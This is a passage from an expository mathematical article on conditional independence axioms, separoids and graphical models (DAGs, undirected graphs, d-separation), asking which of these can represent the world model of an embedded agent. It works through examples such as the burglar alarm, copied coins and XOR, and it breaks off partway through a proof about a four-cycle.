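# Which formal independence structures can represent an embedded agent's world model

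## Conditional independence and the agent that is part of its world

An agent's world model describes what states the world can be in, how likely they are, and which facts carry information about which others. For example, hearing that it rained can help a traveller judge whether a street is slippery, but not once she can see that the street is wet. In probability theory, rain and slipperiness are conditionally independent given wetness. Graphs, vectors of integers and products of sets can all record which conditional independences hold in a model, but they differ in the combinations they can record. These differences matter a good deal when the agent is a physical part of the world it models.

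### Variables, independence and perfect maps

Let Ω be a finite set of possible worlds, and let P assign each world a probability. A random variable X is a function that assigns each world a value. P(x) is the total probability of the worlds where X = x, and P(x,y) is the total probability of the worlds where X = x and Y = y. The pair (X,Y) is also a random variable. If Y is a function of X, so that the value of X determines the value of Y, then Y is a derived variable.

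X is independent of Y given Z, in symbols X ⊥ Y | Z, when all values x, y and z satisfy

P(x,y,z) P(z) = P(x,z) P(y,z).

If y and z can occur together, dividing through gives P(x | y,z) = P(x | z), so someone who already knows z learns nothing about X from y. If z has probability zero, both sides of the product form are zero and the equation holds for every x and y. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) adopts this convention explicitly, and it matters below for actions that an agent is certain not to take.

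A conditional independence (CI) statement has the form X ⊥ Y | Z, and the set of all CI statements that hold among a fixed collection of variables is their independence pattern. *Dependence and Relevance* (2016) describes a distribution by this pattern, without reference to numerical parameters. Some CI statements imply others, so not every set of them can be an independence pattern. The semigraphoid axioms give the basic rules for these implications.

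A structure is a perfect map of a distribution when the conditional independence statements one can read off it are exactly those that hold in the distribution. It is an I-map, which is a weaker standard, when every statement one can read off it holds, even if it omits others that also hold. Verma and Pearl (2013) remark in *Causal Networks*, a 1988 paper that appeared online in 2013, that people often prefer an efficient I-map to an inefficient perfect map. An agent that overlooks an independence uses more storage and time, whereas one that relies on a false independence forms wrong beliefs.

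### Two causes and a common effect

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, used a burglar alarm to show how an observation can create a dependence. In this version, the alarm rings if there is a burglary, an earthquake or both. Each cause has probability 0.1, and neither affects the other.

| Burglary B | Earthquake E | Alarm A | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
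| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Before any observation, B and E are independent (B ⊥ E). The probability of both is 0.01, which is 0.1 × 0.1, and the other three rows factor in the same way. The alarm rings with probability 0.19, and when it does, the probability of a burglary rises to 0.10/0.19, about 0.53. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability of a burglary drops back to 0.01/0.10 = 0.10, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. In the product formula, with all three variables equal to 1, the left side is 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0019 and the right side is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so B ⊥ E | A fails.

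This drop is known as explaining away, and *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) stresses that it requires causes that can substitute for each other. Suppose the alarm rang only when both causes occurred. A ringing alarm would then establish that both had occurred, so neither could explain away the other, and the causes would be dependent given a silent alarm instead. The two alarms have different probabilities but the same independence pattern. Three variables allow nine CI statements, ignoring trivial cases and the order of the two sides, and only B ⊥ E holds for either alarm.

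A directed acyclic graph (DAG) with arrows from B to A and from E to A is a perfect map of this pattern. Under d-separation, the rule for reading CI statements off a DAG, a path is blocked at a node where two arrows meet head to head unless one conditions on that node or on something downstream of it.

To check the downstream case, suppose a neighbour phones (C) with probability 0.8 if the alarm rings and 0.05 if it does not. A call then has probability 0.1925, and it raises the probability of a burglary to about 0.42. News of an earthquake again returns it to 0.10. *D-separation for applied researchers* (2025) explains, using two coins and their sum, that a consequence of a common effect is itself a common effect of the same causes. Conditioning can also remove a dependence. Anyone who knows whether the alarm rang can ignore burglaries and earthquakes when predicting the call, so C ⊥ (B,E)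 | A.

### Why an agent would store independences

Most simply, conditional independences reduce the number of parameters needed to specify a distribution. A distribution over the four binary variables B, E, A and C has 15 free parameters. The independences allow the factorization P(b) P(e) P(a | b,e) P(c | a), which needs 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 8. With twenty binary variables, each depending directly on at most three others, the count falls from 1,048,575 to at most 160. A DAG with these probability tables is a Bayesian network. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) calls the network's graph "a bookkeeping device for conditional independence".

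The independence pattern needs a compact form too. A CI statement assigns each variable to X, Y, Z or none of them, and twenty variables allow about a trillion such assignments. Verma and Pearl give this exponential growth as a reason for using graphs instead of lists. A DAG on twenty nodes has at most 190 arrows.

Independences also keep updates local. When the phone rings, the agent revises its belief about the alarm, and through that its beliefs about burglary and earthquake, but it can leave alone everything that is independent of the call. Without such structure, an exact Bayesian update requires a sum over every state of the world. Levine cites the amount of computation this takes as one reason a bounded reasoner has to approximate.

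Another argument infers an agent's world model from its competence. Richens and Everitt showed in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent which makes nearly optimal decisions across a large enough family of changes to its environment "must have learned a causal model" of what generates its data. As Levine explains, the proof assumes that the agent's utility function, which scores outcomes, is known, and recovers the model from where the agent switches from one action to another. Without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot reveal both goal and model, because many pairings fit the same behaviour. Levine also notes that the theorem leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents that model internally. The theorem further assumes that the agent is told which change is in force and that its decision does not alter the environmental variables that determine its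 score. Neither assumption holds for an agent that is part of the world it models.

### Outside the environment and inside it

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe that harder situation in *Embedded Agency* (2019) through two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he only has to find good inputs. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never needs to think about himself because he is not in the game.

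Emmy is part of the real world she acts in, and the action she takes is one more fact about that world. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it, let alone many to rule out one by one. She is made of the same material as everything else, and other things in the world may resemble her closely enough to predict or copy her.

Alexei's formal counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that when two such agents share a world, each one's true environment contains the other and so falls outside the class of environments it considers. Theorems that assume the true environment is in that class no longer apply. A direct fix would be to have the agent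 predict its own actions together with its observations. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers have usually assumed without proof that this fix fails.

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, make the difference between the two standpoints precise. A model of the environment predicts observations for any sequence of actions it is given. A model of the joint system takes no inputs and predicts both actions and observations. In their example, the agent gets noisy readings of a hidden bit in the environment. One action resets the bit to a fair coin flip, and the other holds it fixed. The environment model needs infinitely many states because evidence about the bit keeps accumulating for as long as the agent holds it fixed. When the environment is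 paired with a controller that never holds more than twice in a row, the joint model needs only five states. But the joint model contains no prediction for a third consecutive hold, and the environment model that Baltieri and colleagues derive from it returns a failure symbol in that case.

### Five requirements

None of these authors lists the requirements an independence structure must meet to represent Emmy's model. The five below are an interpretation of their work, and the later sections test each structure against them.

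1. The structure admits derived variables. Emmy has to think in tables and chairs most of the time and in finer detail when it counts. Demski and Garrabrant compare her position to having several Bayesian networks of different accuracy and no good account of how to move between them. A coarse description is often a function of a fine one, as the temperature of a gas is a function of the kinetic energies of its particles. One could keep separate models and a translation between them, but then a CI statement relating a coarse variable to a fine one has no home in either. Putting both in one DAG brings its own trouble, already visible in the alarm. Since B and E settle A, the statement C ⊥ A | (B,E) holds automatically, yet d-separation does not yield it from the graph in which A points to C. Filan, in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a podcast interview, objects that an agent's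 guesses can be wrong and so are not strictly functions of reality. Garrabrant grants this, and replies that exact functional relations still occur within high-level models.

2. It does not need the variables in advance. AIXI's interface comes with actions, observations and rewards already separated, whereas Emmy has no such interface and may find out that her concepts were badly chosen. In the interview Garrabrant takes an object that bears a 0 or a 1 and is either blue or green, and calls it "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Number and grueness describe the object as completely as number and colour do. But suppose that number and colour are independent and nine objects in ten are green. Then 90% of the zeros are grue and only 10% of the ones, so an agent that started with the wrong pair of variables sees a dependence where a better pair shows none. This requirement is a matter of degree,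 since any finite model starts from some set Ω.

3. It yields an order in time. AIXI's steps come numbered. Emmy must work out what her action can still affect, in a world that also contains her own forecasts. Filan gives the case of a Go player whose expectation of what a move will lead to influences the move, which influences what happens. If the expectation is in turn a function of what happens, the arrows run in a circle, and a DAG allows no circles. Garrabrant's proposal is to place a coarse version of an event no later than the detailed version.

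4. It can mark the agent's choices off from the rest. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that may take five dollars or ten and is certain that it will take the ten. Its expected gain conditional on taking the five involves a division by zero. The independence pattern is no help, because an event of probability zero satisfies the product equation whatever else is true. Something beyond the probabilities has to identify the choice and fix what the alternatives would bring. Garrabrant's earlier formalism of Cartesian frames does so by writing the world as a function of an agent's option and an environment's option, which presupposes the very boundary that Emmy lacks. Copies of her elsewhere in the world make it harder still to say where that boundary runs.

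5. A bounded reasoner can compute with it. This pulls against the freedom to use any variable one likes. Apart from the names of its values, a variable is just a way of dividing Ω into groups. Three binary facts give eight worlds and 4,140 such divisions; four give sixteen worlds and more than ten billion. Demski and Garrabrant might not press the point, for they say that answers to their puzzles need not run on any machine so long as they explain something. They also concede that what makes a theory intractable sometimes makes it too unlike the thing it is about. For a theory of Emmy the danger is acute, since her limited size is part of what the theory has to explain.

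## The axioms of conditional independence and where they fail

The alarm's independence pattern contained a single CI statement, but larger models have many, and some follow from others. Philip Dawid and Wolfgang Spohn worked out basic rules for these inferences around 1980. In 1987 Pearl and Azaria Paz used the name semigraphoid for any set of CI statements closed under four of these rules. Every independence pattern is a semigraphoid. Two further rules, Intersection and Composition, hold in many distributions but not all. Intersection is the bigger problem for an embedded agent, because it fails when a model contains both a detailed variable and a good summary of it.

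### Four rules that always hold

In the rules below, W stands for whatever the agent already knows. Each letter can stand for one variable or several.

1. Symmetry: if X ⊥ Y | W, then Y ⊥ X | W. If Y gives no information about X, then X gives none about Y.
2. Decomposition: if X ⊥ (Y,Z) | W, then X ⊥ Y | W. If two facts together are uninformative about X, so is each of them alone.
3. Weak union: if X ⊥ (Y,Z) | W, then X ⊥ Y | Z,W. Learning one of the two uninformative facts does not make the other informative.
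4. Contraction: if X ⊥ Y | W and X ⊥ Z | Y,W, then X ⊥ (Y,Z) | W. If Y is uninformative, and Z is uninformative to someone who has learned Y, then the two together were uninformative from the start.

Symmetry holds because the product formula P(x,y,w) P(w) = P(x,w) P(y,w) stays the same when X and Y are swapped. Replacing Y with (Y,Z) in the formula and summing over all values of Z gives decomposition. Weak union then follows because P(x | y,z,w) and P(x | z,w) both equal P(x | w).

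Contraction combines two product formulas. Its second premise is

P(x,y,z,w) P(y,w) = P(x,y,w) P(y,z,w).

Multiply both sides by P(w). By the first premise, P(x,y,w) P(w) on the right equals P(x,w) P(y,w), so

P(x,y,z,w) P(y,w) P(w) = P(x,w) P(y,w) P(y,z,w).

If P(y,w) is positive, dividing by it gives the product formula for X ⊥ (Y,Z) | W. If P(y,w) is zero, then P(x,y,z,w) and P(y,z,w) are also zero, so the formula holds because both sides are zero.

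Studený (1994), in *Semigraphoids are Two-Antecedental Approximations of Stochastic Conditional Independence Models*, reports a proof that every valid rule with at most two premises follows from these four. For any two CI statements, some distribution satisfies those statements, everything the four rules derive from them, and no other CI statements. Some valid rules with more premises do not follow from the four, as a later section discusses.

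### Breaking a statement into pairs

An elementary CI statement relates two single variables, given some set of others. The alarm model had C ⊥ (B,E) | A: given the alarm, the neighbour's call is independent of burglary and earthquake together. Decomposition and weak union break this into four elementary statements:

- C ⊥ B | A
- C ⊥ E | A
- C ⊥ B | A,E
- C ⊥ E | A,B

The original statement follows from the first and the last by contraction. In general, for disjoint sets of variables I, J and K, I ⊥ J | K holds exactly when i ⊥ j | L holds for every i in I, every j in J and every set L with K ⊆ L ⊆ (I ∪ J ∪ K) \ {i, j}.

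So an agent only has to record the elementary statements. Six of the nine CI statements about three variables are elementary, so there are 64 possible sets of elementary statements. *Convex Rank Tests and Semigraphoids*, by Morton, Pachter and colleagues, reports that only 22 of these sets are semigraphoids. Twenty variables have about 50 million elementary statements, far fewer than the trillion assignments of the previous section but still too many to list.

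The four statements about the neighbour's call also motivate two further rules. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition Properties of Conditional Independence*, asks which of the four are enough to recover the original statement. Contraction recovers it from the first and last, or from the second and third. Recovering it from the first two, C ⊥ B | A and C ⊥ E | A, requires Composition, while recovering it from the last two requires Intersection. A semigraphoid that satisfies Intersection is a graphoid, and a graphoid that also satisfies Composition is a compositional graphoid.

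### Intersection and shared facts

Intersection is the rule that X ⊥ Y | Z,W and X ⊥ Z | Y,W together give X ⊥ (Y,Z) | W. It fails, with W empty, when X, Y and Z are three records of the same fair coin toss. Only the worlds 000 and 111 can occur, each with probability 1/2. Z determines X, so Y adds no information about X once Z is known, and X ⊥ Y | Z. For the same reason, X ⊥ Z | Y. But X is not independent of (Y,Z), because P(X=0, Y=0, Z=0) is 1/2, whereas P(X=0) P(Y=0, Z=0) is 1/4.

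With three binary variables, this failure always has the same cause. Write p with three digits for the probability of the corresponding values of X, Y and Z. Boege used computer algebra to show that the two premises can hold without the conclusion only if one of these sets of probabilities vanishes:

- p001 = p010 = p101 = p110 = 0, so that Y and Z are always equal
- p000 = p011 = p100 = p111 = 0, so that Y and Z are always opposite

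Intersection can fail even when X is not a copy of another variable. With p000 = p111 = 0.4 and p011 = p100 = 0.1, X agrees with the common value of Y and Z with probability 0.8, and Intersection fails. It also fails for almost any other choice of the four remaining probabilities. Setting all of them to 1/4 is an exception, because X is then independent of Y and Z.

A sensor reading saved in two places has this form. Each record is redundant given the other, but an agent that concluded it could delete both would lose the reading. A Markov boundary of X is a minimal set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant to X. When intersection holds, X has only one Markov boundary, but here Y alone and Z alone both qualify, so an agent choosing what to remember about X could keep either one.

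If every combination of values has positive probability, Intersection holds. The two premises give

P(x | y) = P(x | y,z) = P(x | z)

for every possible pair (y,z). Fix z and let y vary. Since every y is possible together with this z, every P(x | y) equals the same number P(x | z). So learning y never changes the probability of x, and by the first equality learning the pair does not either.

This argument needs less than full positivity. It only requires that a chain of possible pairs connect any two possible values of Y. Draw a bipartite graph with one node for each possible value of Y and one for each possible value of Z, and join y to z when P(y,z) > 0. Let K label the connected component that contains the pair (Y,Z). Either variable alone determines K. Conversely, any label that both variables determine must agree at the two ends of every edge, and so throughout each component, as Hayashi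 and Zhao (2026) explain in *Sufficient Algebras for Conditional Double Markovity*. K therefore captures all the information that can be determined from Y alone and also from Z alone. It is called the Gács–Körner common information of Y and Z, though the name often refers to K's entropy.

Suppose two crude thermometers show whole numbers from 1 to 4. On cold days each shows 1 or 2 at random, and on warm days 3 or 4. The graph has two components, one containing readings 1 and 2 of both thermometers and the other containing readings 3 and 4, so K is the kind of day. Let X be whether a neighbour lights her stove, with a probability that depends only on the kind of day. Either reading reveals the kind of day, so the other adds no information about the stove. Both premises of Intersection therefore hold and its conclusion fails, even though neither reading determines the other.

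The double Markov property does hold in general: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ Z | Y, then X ⊥ (Y,Z) | K. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) proves this by following the edges of the graph. The conditional distribution of X is the same at both ends of any edge, by the equalities above, so it is the same throughout a component, and X depends on Y and Z only through the component label. The converse also holds, since X ⊥ (Y,Z) | K gives both premises by weak union. The premises of Intersection are therefore equivalent to the claim that Y and Z bear on X only through what they share.

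If K is constant, conditioning on it changes nothing, so Intersection holds for every X. Otherwise, X = K is a counterexample. With background knowledge W, one draws a separate graph for each value w. K may contain more information than is needed, and Hayashi and Zhao point out that the conditional distribution of X can serve as the label instead. If there were three kinds of day and the neighbour treated two of them alike, two labels would be enough. Natural latents, a proposal from agent foundations for what makes a good high-level concept, build on shared variables of this sort.

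Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, gives a continuous example. Y falls between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and Z is Y plus a small error, so the two always have the same sign. X is either 0 or 10, depending on the sign of Z, plus noise. In the true causal graph, Y causes Z and Z causes X, but a model in which Y causes both Z and X generates the same distribution. Peters knew of no method that could recover the correct graph from observations alone.

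### Near-copies and summaries

The condition on K is exact, so small errors can make it misleading. Entropy can measure the size of this effect. The entropy H(K) is the sum of −P(k) log₂ P(k) over the possible values of K, so a fair coin has one bit. The mutual information I(Y;Z) = H(Y) + H(Z) − H(Y,Z) is zero exactly when Y and Z are independent. Mutual information is never less than H(K), and *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) notes that the two are equal exactly when Y ⊥ Z | K. In the thermometer example, both quantities are one bit. If one thermometer could show 3 on a cold day, however rarely, a new edge would join the two components. H(K) would then drop from one bit to zero, while the mutual information would hardly change.

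Let Y be a fair coin, and let X and Z be separate copies of it, each wrong one time in a thousand. All eight outcomes have positive probability, so Intersection holds. X ⊥ Z | Y is exactly true, while X ⊥ Y | Z is false, but only by about 0.009 bits of conditional mutual information. An agent that rounded this to zero and applied Intersection would conclude that Y and Z together carry no information about X, when they carry 0.99 bits. An agent with limited data can easily make this mistake, so positivity is less of a safeguard than one might expect from the theorem.

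Nothing protects the intersection axiom when one variable is an exact summary of another. Suppose X is the unknown average number of calls a switchboard gets in a day, Y is the list of counts on ten days and Z is their total. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the total is a sufficient statistic, meaning it contains all the information the list has about the average. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (Constantinou and Dawid, 2015) uses this example to show that sufficiency is a kind of conditional independence. If the agent has a prior over X, then X ⊥ Y | Z. Since the list determines the total, X ⊥ Z | Y also holds. Intersection would then give X ⊥ (Y,Z), which wrongly implies that the ten days of counts carry no information about the average.

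The same argument applies to any coarse description Z of a detailed state Y that predicts X as well as Y does. If Y is informative about X at all, Intersection fails. A structure that imposes Intersection on all its variables therefore cannot represent such a description alongside the state it summarises, and representing both is much of the first requirement on Emmy's model.

### Composition and the fairness of a coin

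Composition is the rule that X ⊥ Y | W and X ⊥ Z | W imply X ⊥ (Y,Z) | W. It fails when Y and Z are informative about X only in combination. An example is two coin tosses, X and Y, and their exclusive or (XOR), Z, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first column of probabilities below is for two fair coins. In the second, X comes up 1 with probability 0.51 and Y is still fair.

| X | Y | Z | Both fair | X at 51% |
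|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.245 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.255 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.255 |

With two fair coins, any two of the three variables are independent. For instance, X and Z are both 1 with probability 0.25, which is 0.5 × 0.5. But any two determine the third, so Z ⊥ X and Z ⊥ Y hold while Z ⊥ (X,Y) fails.

Biasing X makes Y ⊥ Z false. Z is still 1 half the time, but the probability that Z = 1 is now 0.49 when Y = 1 and 0.51 when Y = 0. The difference between these two probabilities would reach two standard errors after about 10,000 tosses.

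X ⊥ Z still holds because it depends on Y being fair (0.255 = 0.51 × 0.5). Composition therefore still fails, this time with X on the left, since X is independent of Y and of Z separately but not of the pair (Y, Z). If Y is also biased, X ⊥ Z fails too. Only X ⊥ Y remains, as in the burglar alarm example, so the premises of Composition are no longer met.

Composition can fail even when noise makes every combination of values possible. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) takes the XOR of two fair coins, replaces it with 0 unless a third coin comes up 1, and then flips the result with a probability below one half. The outcome is still independent of each fair coin separately but dependent on the two together. Boege concludes from a similar case that no condition on which outcomes are possible can guarantee Composition the way connectedness guarantees Intersection.

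Composition also holds for variables with a joint normal distribution, and for three variables when one is a common cause and the other two are independent given it. Boege gives a numerical test that uses the difference I(X;Y) − I(X;Y | Z), where I(X;Y | Z) is the mutual information left after conditioning on Z. Composition holds for these three variables if the difference is at least zero, and Intersection holds if it is at most zero. The difference is +1 bit for the three copies, because they are redundant, and −1 bit for the XOR of two fair coins.

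When Composition fails, an agent that looks for relevant variables one at a time can miss them. In the XOR of fair coins, an agent that wants to predict Z and tests X and Y separately finds each independent of Z and stops. The correctness proof for IAMB, an algorithm that finds Markov boundaries, assumes Composition for this reason. d-separation satisfies both Composition and Intersection, so no DAG is a perfect map of either the three copies or the XOR of fair coins.

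### Independence from structure and from numbers

The two examples differ in how much they depend on the exact probabilities. Suppose X comes up 1 with probability p and Y with probability q, and the tosses do not influence each other. Then X ⊥ Y holds for all p and q. But Z is 1 with probability p when Y = 0 and 1 − p when Y = 1, so if both values of Y are possible, Y ⊥ Z holds only when p = 1/2.

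Garrabrant and colleagues use the term "structural independence" only for the first kind, which comes from the process that generates the values. They prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent for every assignment of probabilities to the separate factors of that process. Here the factors are the two tosses.

By this test, the three copies fail Intersection for structural reasons. X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ Z | Y hold whatever the coin's bias, but X ⊥ (Y,Z) fails unless the coin always lands the same way. The XOR failure disappears when neither coin is exactly fair. An agent might therefore reasonably dismiss independences like those in the XOR example as coincidences, but it cannot dismiss those that copies and summaries produce.

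However, one reason not to ignore the coincidences is that people sometimes arrange exact probabilities on purpose. In a one-time pad, X is a bit of a message, Y is a fair random key and Z is the encrypted bit. The last column of the table shows a case where the message bit is slightly biased and the encrypted bit is still independent of it. An agent that recorded only structural independences would leave out this independence. It would not believe anything false as a result, but its model would lack the property that makes the encryption secure.

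### Separoids and what disjointness hides

The rules so far are usually stated for disjoint sets of variables from a fixed list. On such a list a total is just one more variable, with no special connection to the counts it adds up. Dawid (2001), in *Separoids*, generalised the axioms to remove this limitation. A separoid has an order on its elements and a relation X ⊥ Y | W between them. For random variables, V comes below Y in the order if V is a function of Y, and the smallest element above both Y and Z is the pair (Y,Z). Constantinou and Dawid list five axioms:

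1. If X ⊥ Y | W, then Y ⊥ X | W.
2. X ⊥ Y | Y.
3. If X ⊥ Y | W and V is a function of Y, then X ⊥ V | W.
4. If X ⊥ Y | W and V is a function of Y, then X ⊥ Y | V,W.
5. If X ⊥ Y | W and X ⊥ Z | Y,W, then X ⊥ (Y,Z) | W.

The third and fourth axioms extend decomposition and weak union from parts of Y to arbitrary functions of Y. They yield the independence that d-separation missed in the alarm model. The second axiom gives C ⊥ (B,E) | (B,E). Since the alarm A is a function of B and E, the third axiom then gives C ⊥ A | (B,E).

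If a variable may appear on both sides of an independence statement, the statement can also express that one variable determines another. Studený (2020), in *Contribution of František Matúš to the Research on Conditional Independence*, observes that the product formula makes sense for overlapping sets, and that Y ⊥ Y | X holds exactly when Y is a function of X. To see why, take two different values y and y′ of Y. They cannot occur together, so the left side of the formula is zero, and P(y,x) P(y′,x) = 0. Each possible x therefore allows only one value of Y.

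Restricting independence statements to disjoint sets discards this information. Let Y be either an exact copy of a fair coin X or a copy that is wrong one time in a hundred. X and Y are dependent in both cases, so the pattern of independences between disjoint sets is empty in both. The statement Y ⊥ Y | X distinguishes them because it holds only when the copy is exact. With more variables, determination does affect the disjoint statements, as C ⊥ A | (B,E) shows, but an agent still has to be told separately which variables are functions of which.

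Disjointness also makes Intersection look safer than it is. If we substitute Y for Z in the rule, both premises become X ⊥ Y | Y,W, which is always true, and the conclusion becomes X ⊥ Y | W. Without the restriction, Intersection would therefore imply that any two variables are independent. The restriction forbids this substitution, but it still allows an exact copy of Y under another name, which recreates the three-coin example.

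Dawid's strong separoids have a version of Intersection that avoids the problem. In a strong separoid, any two elements have a meet, which is the largest element below both. If Y determines both V and Z, and if X ⊥ Y | V and X ⊥ Y | Z, then X must be independent of Y given the meet of V and Z. For random variables, the meet is the most detailed variable that is a function of both. On a finite set of worlds, this is Gács and Körner's K, and Doubrovinski notes that this version of Intersection corresponds to the double Markov property.

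Constantinou and Dawid warn that ordinary conditional independence satisfies the strong axiom only under further conditions. In the finite case, worlds of probability zero cause the difficulty. Suppose the agent keeps all eight worlds for the three copied coins, although six have probability zero. If "function of" has to hold in every world, only constants are functions of both Y and Z, so the meet is constant and the axiom wrongly implies that X is independent of the other two. If the order ignores worlds of probability zero, the meet is K and the axiom holds. Emmy cannot simply drop such worlds, because they include the actions she is certain not to take.

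A separoid can be defined without probabilities. Constantinou and Dawid define X to be variation independent of Y given Z when, for any value of Z, learning Y rules out no further values of X. This relation satisfies the same five axioms. They also combine random variables with a non-random variable that indexes regimes, such as whether patients' treatment is observed or assigned. If the outcome is independent of the regime given the treatment, then the treatment has the same consequences whether it was assigned or merely observed. For an agent, this suggests a way to represent a choice without giving it a probability. The axioms still hold in this mixed setting when the random variables are discrete, provided the non-random variable does not appear in the first position, that of X in "X is independent of Y given Z".

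If any function of any variable can be used as a variable, eight worlds allow 4,140 variables and about 71 billion triples for which X ⊥ Y | Z either holds or fails. The axioms make many of these statements redundant, but they do not by themselves provide a compact way to store the rest.

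## What graphs can express

Graphs are the usual compact way to store an independence pattern. Each variable becomes a node, and a test on the paths between nodes yields the conditional independence statements. Undirected graphs and DAGs use different tests, and each can represent patterns that the other cannot. Both have difficulty representing patterns in which one variable is a function of another, a situation an embedded agent can hardly avoid.

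### Separation in undirected graphs

In an undirected graph, a set of nodes C separates A from B if every path from A to B passes through C. The graph then implies A ⊥ B | C. *Algebraic Implicitization Techniques in the Graphical Models Program* (Solus, 2026) gives the example of a disease that spreads between neighbouring plants in a field. If a farmer knows which plants across the middle are infected, inspecting one side gives her no further information about the other.

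One way to build such a graph is to leave out the edge between two variables whenever they are independent given all the others. Solus proves that if every combination of values has positive probability, every separation in the resulting graph holds in the distribution. The proof relies on Intersection, which the three copies of a coin toss violate. For them, the method would leave out every edge and wrongly imply that the copies are all independent.

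A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. By the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, a positive distribution satisfies every independence implied by separation in the graph exactly when it is proportional to a product of functions, one for each clique, each depending only on the variables in its clique. In the field of plants, the cliques are pairs of neighbouring plants.

### Chains, forks and colliders

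DAGs need a different test because the directions of the arrows matter. A path can pass through a node M in three ways.

| Shape | Example, with M in the middle | Not conditioning on M | Conditioning on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | burglary → alarm → phone call | open | blocked |
| Fork | alarm ← earthquake → radio report | open | blocked |
| Collider | burglary → alarm ← earthquake | blocked | open |

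Conditioning on a descendant of a collider also opens the path at that collider. A path is open given C if it is open at every intermediate node, and C d-separates A from B if no path between them is open given C.

*Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) works through a DAG whose five nodes can be read as the season, a sprinkler, rain, a wet street and a slippery street. The season affects the sprinkler and the rain, both of these wet the street, and a wet street is slippery. The season d-separates the sprinkler from the rain, because conditioning on it blocks the fork, and the path through the wet street is blocked when neither the wet street nor its descendant is conditioned on. Conditioning on the slippery street as well removes the separation, because the slippery street is a descendant of the wet street, which is a collider. Someone who knows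 that it is summer and that the street is slippery can infer from the absence of rain that the sprinkler was probably on.

The same test can be run on an undirected graph. To build it, we keep only the nodes in A, B and C and their ancestors, then join any two nodes that still have a child in common and drop the arrowheads. Solus proves that C d-separates A from B in the DAG exactly when it separates them in this "moral" graph. In the street example, conditioning on slipperiness keeps the wet street in the graph, so the sprinkler and the rain are joined.

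*d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 1989; online 2013) gives an algorithm that finds every node d-separated from A by C in time proportional to the number of arrows. The same algorithm can find which probability tables a question depends on. This requires adding an extra parent to each node to stand for its table. A table can be ignored if its extra parent is d-separated from the question. A bounded agent can therefore discard irrelevant parts of its model before it calculates any probabilities, although the remaining calculation may still be long.

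### What d-separation guarantees

A distribution factorizes over a DAG if

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

d-separation is sound, which means that every statement it yields holds in every distribution of this form. To see why, sum out the nodes that the moral graph omits, starting with those that have no children. Their tables sum to one and disappear. Each remaining table involves one node and its parents, which are all joined in the moral graph. If C separates A from B there, no table contains variables from both sides of C. The product therefore splits into one part for each side, and A ⊥ B | C follows.

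The test is also complete, meaning that if C does not d-separate A from B, some distribution that factorizes over the DAG violates A ⊥ B | C. So d-separation finds exactly the CI statements that hold in every distribution that factorizes over the graph. *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (2013) extends the result and takes it as support for Pearl's claim that nobody can improve on the test. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (2013) also proves completeness for partial correlations.

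Pearl and colleagues also report the stronger result that every DAG has a single distribution whose independences are exactly those implied by d-separation. Such a distribution is faithful to the DAG, and the DAG is a perfect map of it. But a distribution that factorizes over a DAG need not be faithful to it. For example, the joint distribution of two independent fair coins and their XOR factorizes over the DAG with an arrow from each coin to the XOR, yet each coin is independent of the XOR, which the DAG does not imply.

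To build a DAG from a distribution, Pearl and colleagues put the variables in some order. For each variable, they find a smallest set of earlier variables that makes the other earlier ones irrelevant, and draw arrows to the variable from that set. This takes only one CI statement per variable, and every other d-separation follows from those statements by the four semigraphoid rules. The resulting DAG is always an I-map, but its arrows depend on the order. If burglary and earthquake come before the alarm, the DAG has two arrows and shows that the causes are independent, whereas if the alarm comes first, it needs three arrows and shows no independence.

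Different DAGs can also imply the same independences. Solus explains that this happens exactly when they join the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders with unjoined parents. The chain rain → wet → slippery therefore implies the same independences as the reversed chain, and as a fork with the wet street as the common cause. An agent that knows only the independences cannot tell which of the three variables came first.

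### The four-cycle and the collider

Suppose four plants stand at the corners of a square, numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order around it, and disease spreads only along the sides. Let the probability of each outcome be proportional to 2 raised to the number of sides whose two plants are in the same state. If plants 1 and 3 are both healthy, plant 2 is infected with probability 1/5, whatever the state of plant 4. More generally, plants 2 and 4 are independent given plants 1 and 3 (2 ⊥ 4 | 1,3), and by symmetry 1 ⊥ 3 | 2,4. Plants 2 and 4 are not independent given plant 1 alone. If plant 1 is healthy, plant 4 is infected with probability 2/7 (about 0.29) when plant 2 is healthy and 5/13 (about 0.38) when plant 2 is infected.

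The undirected square is a perfect map of this pattern, but no DAG is. Solus leaves the proof as an exercise, and it takes only a few steps:

1. In a DAG, two nodes are joined exactly when no set d-separates them. A perfect map would therefore have arrows along the four sides of the square and nowhere else.
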